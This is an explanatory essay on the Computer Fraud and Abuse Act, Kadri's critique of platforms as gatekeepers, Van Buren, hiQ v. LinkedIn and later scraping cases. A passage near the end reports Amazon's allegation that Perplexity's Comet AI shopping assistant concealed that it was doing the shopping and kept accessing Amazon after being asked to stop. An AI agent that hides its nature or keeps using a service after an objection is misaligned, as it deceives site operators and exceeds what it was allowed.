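# Thomas Kadri on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after Van Buren and hiQ v. LinkedIn

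## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Kadri's account of platforms as gatekeepers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking law of the United States. Congress wrote it in the 1980s with break-ins at banks and government agencies in mind. Later amendments widened it so far that it now covers practically every computer on the internet, including the servers behind ordinary public websites. Someone who violates it can face prosecution, a private lawsuit, or both. Companies have used it against hackers, and also against competitors and researchers who were scraping pages that anyone could read. (Scraping means extracting data from a website and copying it into structured form, usually with automated software.)

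Thomas Kadri is a law professor who thinks the CFAA should not apply to publicly accessible websites at all. According to the University of Georgia's profile *Thomas E. Kadri*, he joined the university in 2020, the year he finished a doctorate in law at Yale, and has since moved to the University of Miami. The University of Georgia School of Law describes his focus as the regulation of privacy, speech and abuse.

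Kadri made the argument in two articles, written while the courts were changing the law. His *Digital Gatekeepers* (2021) appeared in the Texas Law Review that April. By then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had issued its first ruling in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2019), in favor of a start-up that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The Supreme Court had heard Van Buren v. United States but would not decide it until June 2021. The companion article, *Platforms as Blackacres* (2022), was published after Van Buren, although Kadri had posted a version in 2020.

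### What the statute prohibits

Kadri traces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager mistakes a Pentagon weapons system for a computer game. Ronald Reagan watched it in 1983 and later interrupted a meeting to ask his generals whether the plot was plausible. Congress acted in 1984, partly because of his concern.

The relevant provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information from a "protected computer" by doing so. Laurent Sacharoff shows in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* (2020) that most of those words do very little to narrow the offense. Courts have read "accesses" so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. According to a 1986 House report, "obtains information" includes merely looking at it. The original 1984 statute limited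 the information to classified material and the records of banks and credit agencies, but in 1996 and afterwards Congress extended the provision to any information on any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce. That includes, at a minimum, everything connected to the internet.

A visit to a newspaper's front page satisfies every element of the offense except the one about authorization. The visitor need not have a bad motive or cause any damage. The basic offense is a misdemeanor, but prosecutors can raise it to a felony by showing that the information was worth $5,000, even if the defendant only viewed it. This offense is also the part of the CFAA that lawyers use most. Sacharoff cites a count by the legal scholar Jonathan Mayer in which 47 percent of criminal CFAA cases and 67 percent of civil ones included it.

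Liability therefore depends on the meaning of "authorization", which Congress never defined. It did define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts tend to apply that phrase to insiders, such as employees, and "without authorization" to outsiders, who are Kadri's main concern.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor whose 2016 article Kadri relies on, reads "without authorization" as referring to what the computer's owner has said about a use. On this reading, the statute cannot supply a list of forbidden acts, and Grimmelmann thinks the many lawyers who find the undefined word "authorization" hopelessly vague are asking the wrong question. Kadri gives the example of a headline on the *Los Angeles Times* website. A prankster who changes it commits vandalism, while an editor who changes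 it back is doing maintenance. Sacharoff reaches much the same view from criminal law. He argues that the phrase means "stay out" and that courts have made a plain term vague by trying to fix it.

Sacharoff would limit guilt under the statute to people who knew their access was unauthorized. This would spare a twelve-year-old who opens a Facebook account unaware of the minimum age. Kadri finds the proposal persuasive but notes that courts have shown no sign of adopting it. It would also do little for the people Kadri worries about most. A researcher who has received a lawyer's letter knows that the platform objects, and Sacharoff accepts that someone who ignores the owner's personal instruction to stay off has almost certainly broken the law.

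### From land to websites

If authorization means the owner's consent, courts need a way to tell when an owner has withheld it, and Kadri argues that they borrowed one from land law.

Kadri prefers to call a landowner's right to exclude others a gatekeeper right, because it is also a power to choose whom to let in and on what terms. A homeowner can invite a guest, set rules, and order the guest to leave for breaking them or for no reason. But the owner must give notice, because people can't respect a refusal they have no way of discovering. Notice can be actual, meaning a direct communication such as shouting at someone to get off the lawn; constructive, such as a sign in a conspicuous place; or implicit, such as a fence.

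Kadri finds an online counterpart for each: a cease-and-desist letter, the terms of service, and a technical barrier. The cases he cites support some of these comparisons more strongly than others.

The cease-and-desist letter has the best support. In the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called Facebook v. Power Ventures, Power ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In December 2008 it began a promotion that offered $100 to the first hundred people who brought in a hundred friends, and it sent invitations through its users' Facebook accounts with their permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

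The court held that Power violated the CFAA only once it ignored the letter, because until then it had implied permission to access Facebook. After that, the users' consent was not enough, because Facebook had explicitly revoked its own. (A civil plaintiff must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the hours that Facebook's employees spent responding met this requirement.) The judges added that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", cannot create liability. So in the Ninth Circuit, a prohibition that could not create CFAA liability as a term of service could do so once a lawyer put it in a letter.

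Posted rules have weaker legal support. People usually cite the First Circuit's *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation* (2003). Former employees of EF, a student travel company, had started a rival called Explorica and hired Zefer to build a scraper that collected two years of prices from EF's public website. Explorica then undercut those prices by an average of five percent. The trial judge had ruled that the scraping went beyond the "reasonable expectations" of ordinary users. The appeals court rejected that test as too imprecise and said a site owner who wants to ban scrapers can say so on the page.

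But EF had posted no such ban at the time, so the remark did not affect the outcome. The court left the injunction in place only because it stopped Zefer from helping Explorica, which had apparently misused confidential information. The case also arose under a neighboring provision that deals with fraud. Kadri overstates the ruling when he writes that it gave website owners "unreviewable gatekeeper rights". The First Circuit expressly left open whether public policy might limit some restrictions, and said that an attempt to bar competitors from even looking at the site "would raise serious public policy concerns".

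Kadri cites other authority for constructive notice, including a 1998 ruling for America Online. He also cites United States v. Drew (2009), where a judge accepted that breaking a platform's rules against lying about one's age or identity could violate the CFAA, but threw out the conviction on constitutional grounds. Sacharoff reports that courts have rarely, if ever, held someone liable for breaching terms she had not read or could not understand.

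Kadri's example of implicit notice is Craigslist v. 3Taps (2013), in which a California federal court accepted that continuing to use Craigslist despite its technical blocks was access without authorization. Craigslist had also sent a letter, so the case doesn't show whether a block alone would make access unauthorized.

Together, these rulings produce what Kadri calls the blackacre principle, after law teachers' name for an imaginary plot of land. Under this principle, a website owner who gives notice may exclude anyone for any reason, and criminal and tort law back the exclusion. The owner may enforce its rules against some visitors and waive them for others. It may also keep collecting and selling the information it forbids outsiders to gather.

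This right is stronger than the one many landowners have. Kadri notes that excluding people tends to get harder as a landowner lets more people in. Some states require a personal warning before someone in a shop or mall becomes a trespasser, and civil-rights law prohibits turning people away for certain reasons. He criticizes courts for often treating a website with millions of daily visitors like a private house.

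Sacharoff is less impressed by the contrast, since ordinary trespass law does let stores, malls and parks set conditions of entry and call the police on people who break them. If that is too much power for a private company, he thinks Congress should abolish the trespass provision, as he recommends at the end of his article, and courts shouldn't pretend that "authorization" means something else. Kadri doesn't really dispute the point about interpretation. He calls Grimmelmann's reading astute and concedes that if websites are like private land, it follows that platforms can exclude whomever they like. But he doubts that the law should give platforms that right.

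### Private policymaking

Kadri's reason is that a rule about consent ends up settling questions that have little to do with hacking. He discusses four of them.

On competition, Kadri describes Southwest Airlines v. Farechase (2004). A travel company collected flight times and fares from Southwest's website, and a Texas federal court let the airline's CFAA claim proceed because Southwest had repeatedly told the company to stop. Kadri suspects that shoppers lose when sellers can block comparison tools. He cites a study of an Israeli law that made grocery chains publish their prices in digital form, after which prices fell by around 5 percent. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the Israeli chains had a legal duty to disclose, and a right to scrape might not have the same effect.

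Kadri's concern about Power Ventures is its effect on innovation. His other example is Gobo, an experimental service led by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, which combined a user's social media feeds and replaced the platforms' ranking algorithms with sliders the user could adjust. Facebook let Gobo show only a limited set of posts from public pages and could withdraw that access at any time. Kadri concedes that some such services depend on users handing over their login details, and so do more than read public pages, but he thinks the same legal power is at work.

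Research provides the most direct example. In 2010 Pete Warden published an analysis of social networks that drew on 210 million public Facebook profiles. Facebook threatened to sue him for not getting written permission and demanded that he delete the data. No court ever ruled on the matter, and Kadri's point is that the threat was enough. A journalist Kadri interviewed for *Platforms as Blackacres* would speak only anonymously, because his lawyer feared that describing how he gathered information from websites would amount to a confession. Kadri also observes that Facebook chose favored academics for data-sharing partnerships, which gave researchers a motive not to annoy the company they were studying.

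Kadri finally turns to privacy. LinkedIn defended its ban on scraping as a protection for its members while it sold recruiters alerts about changes to those members' profiles. The CFAA does not prevent such sales, because a platform cannot trespass on its own servers. Kadri also discusses two former Twitter employees whom prosecutors accused of spying on dissidents for Saudi Arabia. They had looked into more than 6,000 accounts, yet the government brought no CFAA charge. He suggests that they may have been "authorized" as insiders, though he admits this is a guess.

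Kadri acknowledges that some of these restrictions might be good policy. But he objects to letting platforms decide, and to the lack of any check on their decisions when they earn their money from the data.

### Sandvig v. Barr and Kadri's position in April 2021

In Sandvig v. Barr, a group of researchers including Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson wanted to scrape housing and employment websites for signs of discrimination. They conceded that the sites' terms of service prohibited it. Before anyone could sue them, they sued the federal government with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, seeking a judgment that the CFAA could not lawfully be used against them.

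Kadri describes two rulings by the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. In 2018 the court found that the researchers had a plausible First Amendment interest, but it avoided many of the constitutional claims by reading the statute narrowly. It said scraping was "merely a particular use of information that plaintiffs are entitled to see". In March 2020 it went further and divided the internet into public sites, where nobody needs authorization, and private sites, where visitors do. On this view, the CFAA applies only when someone bypasses an authentication gate, a barrier such as a password that checks who a user is. The planned scraping of public sites was therefore not a crime. An appeal was pending when *Digital Gatekeepers* appeared.

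Kadri welcomed the outcomes of Sandvig and the 2019 hiQ ruling, calling them "quite remarkable" in light of the earlier cases. But he wrote, "I have doubts about the statutory analysis," and pointed to Sacharoff's argument about the amendments. The Ninth Circuit had inferred that Congress meant to protect only private information, because the original statute covered a short list of sensitive records on closed systems. Sacharoff replies that Congress deleted that list and extended the provision to any information on any connected computer, so the text no longer drew a line between public and private information that a password could mark.

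Kadri thought it "doubtful" that the Supreme Court would reach and resolve the doctrine's many muddles in Van Buren, which concerned a police officer who had misused a database he was allowed to search. Older precedents still favored platforms in many circuits, and companies could keep sending cease-and-desist letters that did not mention hiQ or Sandvig.

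## What Van Buren and hiQ decided about authorization, and what they left open

The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* on June 3, 2021, two months after *Digital Gatekeepers* came out. The case concerned a search of a police database, not scraping. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office. To see how far Van Buren would go for money, the FBI had Albo offer him about $5,000 to look up a license plate in the state's law enforcement database, supposedly to check whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. His department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes, so he knew he was breaking its rules.

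A jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding his authorized access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett.

### The argument over "so"

Both sides agreed that Van Buren was allowed to use the computer and had obtained information from it. The outcome depended on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain", which is part of the statute's definition of exceeding authorized access.

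The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances". On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help draft a résumé for a competitor. Van Buren took "so" to mean "by using a computer he is authorized to access", because the definition mentions no other way of obtaining information before that word. On his reading, the employee could open the folder for any reason, but would break the law by getting into a different folder he had no access to.

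Barrett adopted Van Buren's reading. She wrote that "so" normally refers back to something already stated, whereas the circumstances the government relied on could come from anywhere, including a private contract. The government objected that her reading made "so" superfluous. She answered that without the word, a person who broke into electronic personnel files could defend himself by showing that he was entitled to ask for paper copies.

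She also thought this reading made the two halves of the offense consistent, because courts would ask the same question whether the charge was access without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Under this "gates-up-or-down inquiry," as she called it, a person either can or cannot access a computer, or an area within it. The government wanted purpose to matter only for people already authorized to use the computer. It could not explain why Congress would forbid looking at information for an improper purpose but not forbid using the computer itself for an improper purpose.

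If breaking a computer-use policy is a crime, Barrett added, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals", including people who read the news at work or use a pseudonym on Facebook. Guilt could also depend on how an employer worded its policy. She presented these consequences as extra support for a conclusion that the text already required.

The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 19-783*, records that Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito joined Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent. Thomas argued from property law, which has long punished people who go beyond an owner's consent. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, he compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a car but "cannot take it for a joyride". He also thought an ordinary reader of English would say Van Buren had exceeded his access. Barrett conceded that this might have been a good argument if Congress had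 not supplied its own definition. The valet comparison would suit platforms well, since they could argue that they let the public onto their websites to browse but not to scrape.

### What counts as a gate

In footnote 8, Barrett declined to decide whether only technological limits can close a gate or whether courts should also look at "limits contained in contracts or policies". This is odd in a case about a workplace policy. The most likely explanation is that Van Buren's department had restricted the purposes for which he could use records but had not put any records off limits to him. The answer might be different for a rule that shuts someone out of an area altogether.

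Footnote 9 of Van Buren lends support to a technological test for authorization. In it, Barrett observed that the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords treats authorization as authentication, which depends on whether a user's credentials let him past the gate.

In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Orin Kerr (2021) gives footnote 8 more weight. Kerr, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, wants courts to distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps", which slow a visitor down without making the visit a trespass. His test is whether the site requires authentication. He admits that the footnote puzzled him, and he reads the opinion as leaving lower courts to work out which barriers are real.

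In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, another law professor, Paul Ohm, agrees with Kerr about most cases. He expects courts to find liability for breaking terms of service "rarely, if ever", because the terms companies have sued over mostly restricted the purpose or manner of access, which no longer matters. He also thinks a gate should be visible, and a clause buried in text that nobody reads is not.

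Ohm disagrees with Kerr about cease-and-desist letters. He argues that a platform can deny access as clearly with a letter as with a password, and that the phrase "exceeds authorized access" gives no reason to value ten hours of programming over ten hours of legal work. He thinks lawyers who insist on a code-based barrier have picked up a libertarian habit of treating software as a fact of nature. He also wants platforms to be able to use the CFAA against Clearview AI, which scraped millions of photographs from social media to build a facial recognition system for the police.

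As Ohm says, the statute does not mention code. But a password requirement applies to everyone, while a letter lets a company single out one critic or competitor, which is the power Kadri objects to. Ohm would give no effect to letters that cite only the CFAA, and he suggests that Congress require some independent legal ground. That might not restrain platforms much, because his examples of such a ground include breach of contract, and platforms write their own terms.

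Kadri doubted in April that the Court would clear up the confusion in the law. He was right about the question that matters most to scrapers, because Justice Barrett's opinion left open whether a platform can deny authorization through words alone, without a technical barrier. But Van Buren helped his side more than he had expected. It rejected the theory, accepted by several circuits, that people violate the Act by using permitted access for an improper purpose, and it gave the Ninth Circuit a new argument when hiQ came back.

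### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that members had made visible to everyone. It sold employers two products based on this information. Keeper predicted which employees competitors were likely to recruit, and Skill Mapper summarized the skills of a workforce. LinkedIn knew about the business for years. According to the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), at least ten LinkedIn representatives attended hiQ's conferences, and one LinkedIn employee won an award there in 2016.

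LinkedIn gave all three forms of notice that Kadri borrows from land law. It banned scraping in its user agreement and in its robots.txt file, which lists the pages bots may visit. It ran software to detect and block bots, and stopped about 95 million scraping attempts a day. In May 2017 it sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter threatening claims under the CFAA and other laws. Within a month, LinkedIn's chief executive described plans on television to make more use of members' data, and the company later launched a product similar to hiQ's Skill Mapper.

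hiQ sued first. In 2017 the trial court issued a preliminary injunction that made LinkedIn withdraw the letter, remove its technical barriers to hiQ and put up no new ones. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2019. In June 2021 the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of Van Buren, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the injunction again.

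The hiQ judges distinguished computers open to everyone from computers that require permission, which a given visitor either has or lacks. In their view, the gates Barrett described in Van Buren exist only on computers that require permission. A public web page has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place", so a company can ban a visitor without making that visitor's access "without authorization". The decision in Power Ventures could stand because Facebook had kept its members' data behind a login.

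LinkedIn had a good textual reply. In 1996 Congress added the word "nonpublic" to a neighboring provision about government computers but not to the one at issue, which suggests that the provision at issue covers public websites too. The judges answered that Congress only wanted to stop people from using their access to an agency's public website as an excuse for entering its private systems. That explains why Congress added the word to one provision, but not why it left it out of the other. The court also repeated the argument Sacharoff had criticized, which relied on the original 1984 statute. Van Buren strengthened the support for the court's conclusion, though Barrett's majority had not considered a public website.

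The hiQ ruling is also weaker than descriptions of it often suggest. A party seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it will probably win. The Ninth Circuit accepts "serious questions" about the merits instead when the hardship falls much more heavily on that party, and hiQ said it would go out of business without LinkedIn's data. The CFAA came up only because LinkedIn argued that it overrode hiQ's state-law claims. The court held that hiQ had raised a serious question about the statute, and added that access to public data was "likely" not a violation. It made no final finding that hiQ had complied with the CFAA, and hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on a contract claim.

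### One scraper and five barriers

Suppose a researcher uses a script to collect job advertisements from a large website whose terms of service forbid scraping. If the site does nothing else to stop this, the researcher is probably safe from the CFAA everywhere. The Ninth Circuit had already held in Power Ventures that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Other circuits could still cite footnote 8, but they would have trouble reconciling liability with Barrett's remarks about dating profiles and pseudonyms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reads Van Buren to mean that clever drafting will not easily turn a website's terms into criminal law. No one has tested a clause that puts a particular page off limits to everyone.

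Prosecution is less likely still. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people only for violating a website's terms of service, or for good-faith security research. Its earlier policy, which Barrett had criticized, said only that charges over terms of service "may not be warranted". But defendants can't enforce the new policy, and the department can change it. It also doesn't affect private lawsuits, the main risk for most scrapers. Under the policy, someone who has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter counts as no longer authorized.

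If the website's lawyers do send the researcher such a letter, the answer depends on where the case is heard. In the Ninth Circuit, the letter probably changes nothing while the advertisements stay open to everyone, because hiQ was in the same position. A federal trial court in Delaware followed hiQ on public data in a dispute between the airline Ryanair and the travel company Booking, as the lawyer Kieran McCarthy explained in *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere in the country, so a judge there could adopt Ohm's view instead. Kadri's warning that companies could keep sending these letters still holds, although a recipient in California now has a much stronger reply.

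An IP block is harder to classify because it is a technological barrier but does not check anyone's identity, so it would fail Kerr's authentication test. The Ninth Circuit said that a violation involves getting around "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", and a block aimed at one scraper is hardly a generally applicable rule. The hiQ injunction also required LinkedIn to remove its blocks, but the court never ruled separately on whether evading one violates the CFAA. Craigslist v. 3Taps, which treated such evasion as unauthorized access, is difficult to defend in the Ninth Circuit after hiQ, but courts elsewhere can still follow it.

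The site might instead move its advertisements behind a login but give a free account to anyone who asks. Ohm cites several scholars who think such an account should not count as a gate. The Ninth Circuit seems to think it does, since it used Facebook's login to distinguish Power Ventures from hiQ. Ryanair v. Booking is the fullest test so far. Ryanair, which showed some fares only to logged-in users, wanted to stop Booking from reselling its flights and sent cease-and-desist letters. In July 2024, a Delaware jury found that Booking had violated the CFAA and caused a loss of exactly $5,000, the minimum for a civil claim. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, attributes that figure to a confusing jury instruction.

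In January 2025 Judge William Bryson overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved even $5,000 of loss attributable to Booking, according to Irish Legal News' *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*. But according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he also concluded that once an owner sends a cease-and-desist letter, the CFAA forbids collecting information that anyone could see with a free account. This did not affect the result, but it is bad news for the researcher. Ryanair appealed the loss ruling to the Third Circuit. EFF filed a brief arguing that using a valid login is not hacking, and pointed out that Ryanair never deactivated the accounts. That argument fits footnote 9 well, because the credentials did let their users past the gate.

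A researcher who gets in with a stolen or guessed password violates the CFAA on anyone's reading. The law is harder to apply when an account holder willingly shares a password with the researcher, or uses it on the researcher's behalf, and the platform objects. In Power Ventures, the court held that the user's permission is not enough after the platform has revoked its own. In November 2025 Amazon relied on the same theory to sue Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon for customers, including in password-protected parts of the store. Amazon said that Perplexity hid the fact that Comet was doing the shopping and refused to stop when asked. A trial court issued a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold in March 2026 and vacated it on August 4.

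McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant was a tool and the customer using it was the one who accessed Amazon. They did not decide whether the customers' permission was enough. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability. They distinguished Power Ventures without overruling it, so the older rule still applies to a company that logs in to customers' accounts from its own computers.

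The ruling may have shifted the legal risk to the customers. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate their access through its terms of service. In comments below McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against customers. He also expects courts to examine how much the makers of such software help their users, and to hold a company responsible if it helps too much.

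Amazon seems to be pursuing that second possibility. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The judges had limited their decision to the record before them, so evidence that Perplexity plays a larger part in reaching Amazon's servers could bring the case back under Power Ventures.

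## Kadri's case for a First Amendment limit and new legislation

Van Buren and hiQ were about what Congress meant by "authorization". In *Platforms as Blackacres*, Kadri argues that the First Amendment bars the government from enforcing a platform's refusal to authorize access to many websites, whatever Congress meant. He first posted the argument in 2020, and it doesn't depend on how Van Buren was decided.

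If Kadri is right, the First Amendment limit would reach further than either Van Buren or hiQ. *Digital Gatekeepers* notes that all fifty states have computer-trespass laws resembling the CFAA. A federal court's reading of the CFAA does not control what those laws mean, but the First Amendment applies to them too. Congress could also undo hiQ by rewriting the CFAA, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

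### The constitutional argument

Kadri starts from the position that the Constitution protects people who gather information already in the public sphere. The closest judicial support is the 2018 ruling in Sandvig, in which researchers wanted to test job and housing sites for discrimination. The government argued that the First Amendment does not entitle people to acquire information in whatever way they like. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court answered that the researchers were not trying to make private websites give them information that others could not get. Proskauer's *Such Scraping “Plausibly Falls within the Ambit of the First Amendment”* also quotes the court's concern that using the CFAA to enforce terms of service "threatens to burden a great deal of expressive activity". The ruling is limited support for Kadri because the court eventually resolved the case by interpreting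 the statute.

Kadri next argues that cyber-trespass law puts the state's force behind a platform's refusal. He borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, who separates exclusion through self-help from exclusion through law. A landowner can build a fence, but a novelist can't post a guard at every photocopier, so the government makes copying illegal. In Kadri's view, lawmakers choose whether to add legal exclusion, even where an owner has already built a fence. He would generally let platforms slow scrapers down with code, but he would not let a platform sue, or a prosecutor charge, someone who obtained public information anyway.

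His last premise is that platforms have unlimited discretion over access. Under the blackacre principle, a platform can admit a friendly academic and threaten a critical one, and the courts will back either choice without asking why. Kadri concludes that the law violates the First Amendment when it gives platforms this power over information that is already public. He still wants computer-trespass law to protect privacy strongly on websites that are not open to the public.

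### When a website counts as public

The argument then depends on which websites are public. Kadri says courts should decide this by looking at "the social structure of communicative practices" on a particular site, not merely at whether it has a password. That suggests asking who can actually take part and whether people there are communicating with the world or with a limited group.

Kadri illustrates the problem with passwords using SSRN, a website where scholars post their papers. SSRN began prompting readers to log in, probably to disrupt automated downloads, but anyone can open an account and read any article. He thinks nobody should risk a lawsuit or jail for reading his work there. If a login requirement were enough to make access a trespass, a platform could regain the power to choose its readers by adding a registration form. He would say the same of a site that charges, provided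 it accepts anyone who pays. Under his approach, a person who bypassed a newspaper's paywall would not commit computer trespass, although Kadri notes that contract or copyright law might still apply.

Two invented cases show how far Kadri's test differs from the authentication test in Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016).

A social network might have 300 million members and give a free account to anyone with an email address. If a researcher bypassed the login page and collected job titles that every member can see, a court that treated every login as a gate would find a violation. Kadri would call these profiles public, and Kerr might well agree, because he makes an exception for sites that let in anyone who signs up. If the researcher also collected posts that members had shared with only thirty friends, those posts would look private. But Kadri's formula refers to websites, and this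 one is partly public and partly private. A discussion group on the same network with 200,000 members, each approved by a moderator, would be even harder to classify.

In the other case, parents post baby photographs on a page with no password and give the address to twelve relatives. No search engine lists the page. A stranger guesses the address and copies the pictures. Under an authentication test, the stranger has done nothing unlawful, and Kerr specifically lists hidden addresses among the measures too weak to close off a page. Kadri's test seems to favor the opposite result, since twelve relatives looking at photographs are not addressing the public.

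That may not help the family much. If the page is private, the First Amendment lets legislators protect it, but some statute still has to do so, and under the reasoning in hiQ the CFAA probably doesn't. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Kadri also wants the law to reward platforms for building barriers that effectively seclude private spaces, and an address that a stranger can guess is a weak barrier.

### Private refusals and fair warning

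An obvious reply to Kadri is that the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies like LinkedIn. A writer at the technology site Techdirt had a similar concern about Sandvig, in which the judge relied on Packingham v. North Carolina (2017). In Packingham, the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The writer feared that people would stretch this limit on government into a right to use any website they liked.

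That criticism mostly doesn't apply to Kadri's argument, because he doesn't claim that a platform must serve everyone. LinkedIn could still try to block hiQ's bots, but it couldn't have anyone punished for getting past the blocks to public profiles. A criminal conviction is plainly an act of government. For private lawsuits, Kadri cites the law professors Daniel Solove and Neil Richards, who observed that a state can sometimes censor just as effectively through private law.

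A stronger version of the objection is that police officers also enforce a shopkeeper's refusal when they remove a trespasser, and the shopkeeper needs no First Amendment justification. In Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner (1972), the Supreme Court held that protesters had no First Amendment right to hand out leaflets in a privately owned mall, even though the mall was open to the public. So state enforcement alone can't justify a First Amendment limit. Kadri needs a reason to treat websites differently, and his best one is that the information is already public. The protesters wanted to use the owner's property to speak, while a person scraping LinkedIn wants to read what LinkedIn shows everyone. That is a real difference, but a court could accept it and still let a company decide how bots use its servers.

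The other difficulty is fair warning, because people need to know in advance what a criminal statute forbids, and a test based on the social structure of communication makes that hard. An authentication test is crude, but a programmer can apply it before running a script. A cease-and-desist letter gives even clearer warning, which is awkward for Kadri because such letters are one of the main tools he wants to take away from platforms.

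Under Kadri's rule about accounts, a site is public if anyone can join by giving basic details or paying a fee. That makes the 300-million-member network public, but it leaves the status of the moderated group and the family page uncertain. This uncertainty would do less harm if courts also adopted Sacharoff's proposal to convict only people who knew that their access was unauthorized.

### Three proposals to Congress

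In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Kadri asks Congress for three changes. He thinks each has some merit alone, but that only all three together would address his concerns.

Under Kadri's proposal, Congress would first declare that the CFAA does not apply to publicly accessible websites. When Congress passed the law, only about 2,000 computers had an internet connection and there were no websites, so a rule based on the operator's consent made more sense. Kadri recommends two existing drafts as models because he finds them clearer than the alternatives. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer, would apply the statute only to people who circumvent a barrier that effectively controls access. Christine Galbraith, a law professor, would give immunity to anyone who obtains "information on public display". Galbraith's definition covers only information available without a fee, so Congress would have to change it to match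 Kadri's view of paid accounts.

Kadri doubted that platforms would respond by hiding more of their content, because that would lose them users and profits. But X, formerly Twitter, has since allowed access only to logged-in users to limit scraping, according to Solove and Hartzog's *The Great Scrape* (2025). Under Kadri's proposal, a login that anyone can get would not restore X's right to sue under the CFAA, but it still makes scraping harder.

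Kadri next proposes that Congress require some forms of interoperability, meaning that different companies' services can work together. He also wants to protect "adversarial" interoperability, where a newcomer connects to an established service against its wishes. These proposals are meant for services such as Gobo and Power Ventures, which need data from users' own accounts and would gain little from a rule about public pages. People stay on a large network because their friends are there. If a new service could exchange messages and posts with Facebook, users could leave Facebook without losing touch.

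Kadri starts with the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill from 2019 that would make platforms with 100 million monthly users let people transfer their data to competitors through a standard interface. Users could also appoint a custodian, registered with the Federal Trade Commission, to manage their accounts on several platforms. A platform could block a custodian only for repeatedly facilitating fraud or malicious activity. Kadri thinks the bill needs more protection against lawsuits, because platforms could still bring claims under the CFAA, copyright law or state trespass law. He wants interoperability legislation to override those claims.

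The response by another law professor, Anupam Chander, is most persuasive on this point. In *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle* (2021), written after Van Buren, Chander broadly sympathizes with Kadri but doubts that anyone can easily say how much control a platform should keep. He sees Power Ventures' $100 promotion as the kind of competition a world with many Facebooks would bring, but the promotion also meant sending advertisements to users' friends.

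He then turns to Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 a Cambridge researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, offered a Facebook app that up to 270,000 people used. The app collected information about them and their friends, and Kogan violated Facebook's terms by passing it on for use in political advertising. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission. Chander concedes that the company's talk of privacy often serves its own interests, but the size of the settlement gives it another reason to be cautious.

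Kogan did not scrape public pages, so the scandal is weak evidence against Kadri's proposed change to the CFAA. It is a more serious problem for compulsory interoperability, because connected services may need information about people who never chose to use those services.

Chander adds that platforms hold data from many countries. He discusses a proposal by Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, to make large platforms share data with vetted researchers and protect them from lawsuits over it. Congress can grant immunity from claims under American law but not under European law. Kadri's interoperability law would have the same problem, since a platform that obeyed it might break European privacy law.

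### Clearview AI and the privacy gap

Kadri also proposes a federal privacy law, which he thinks becomes essential if his other two proposals succeed. LinkedIn may have had selfish reasons for invoking its members' privacy, but the CFAA was one of the few legal tools available against a company copying their profiles in bulk. The Ninth Circuit decided that, on the evidence it had, the members' privacy did not outweigh hiQ's interest in staying in business. Kadri warned after the 2019 ruling that if courts everywhere followed it, anyone could legally gather "troves of data from the internet".

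Kadri's example of the danger is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. By the time he wrote, it had copied more than three billion photographs and was selling its service to businesses as well as the police. An officer can upload a picture from a surveillance camera and get back a name and social media accounts. Without such a service, hardly anyone could have used these publicly visible photographs to identify a stranger.

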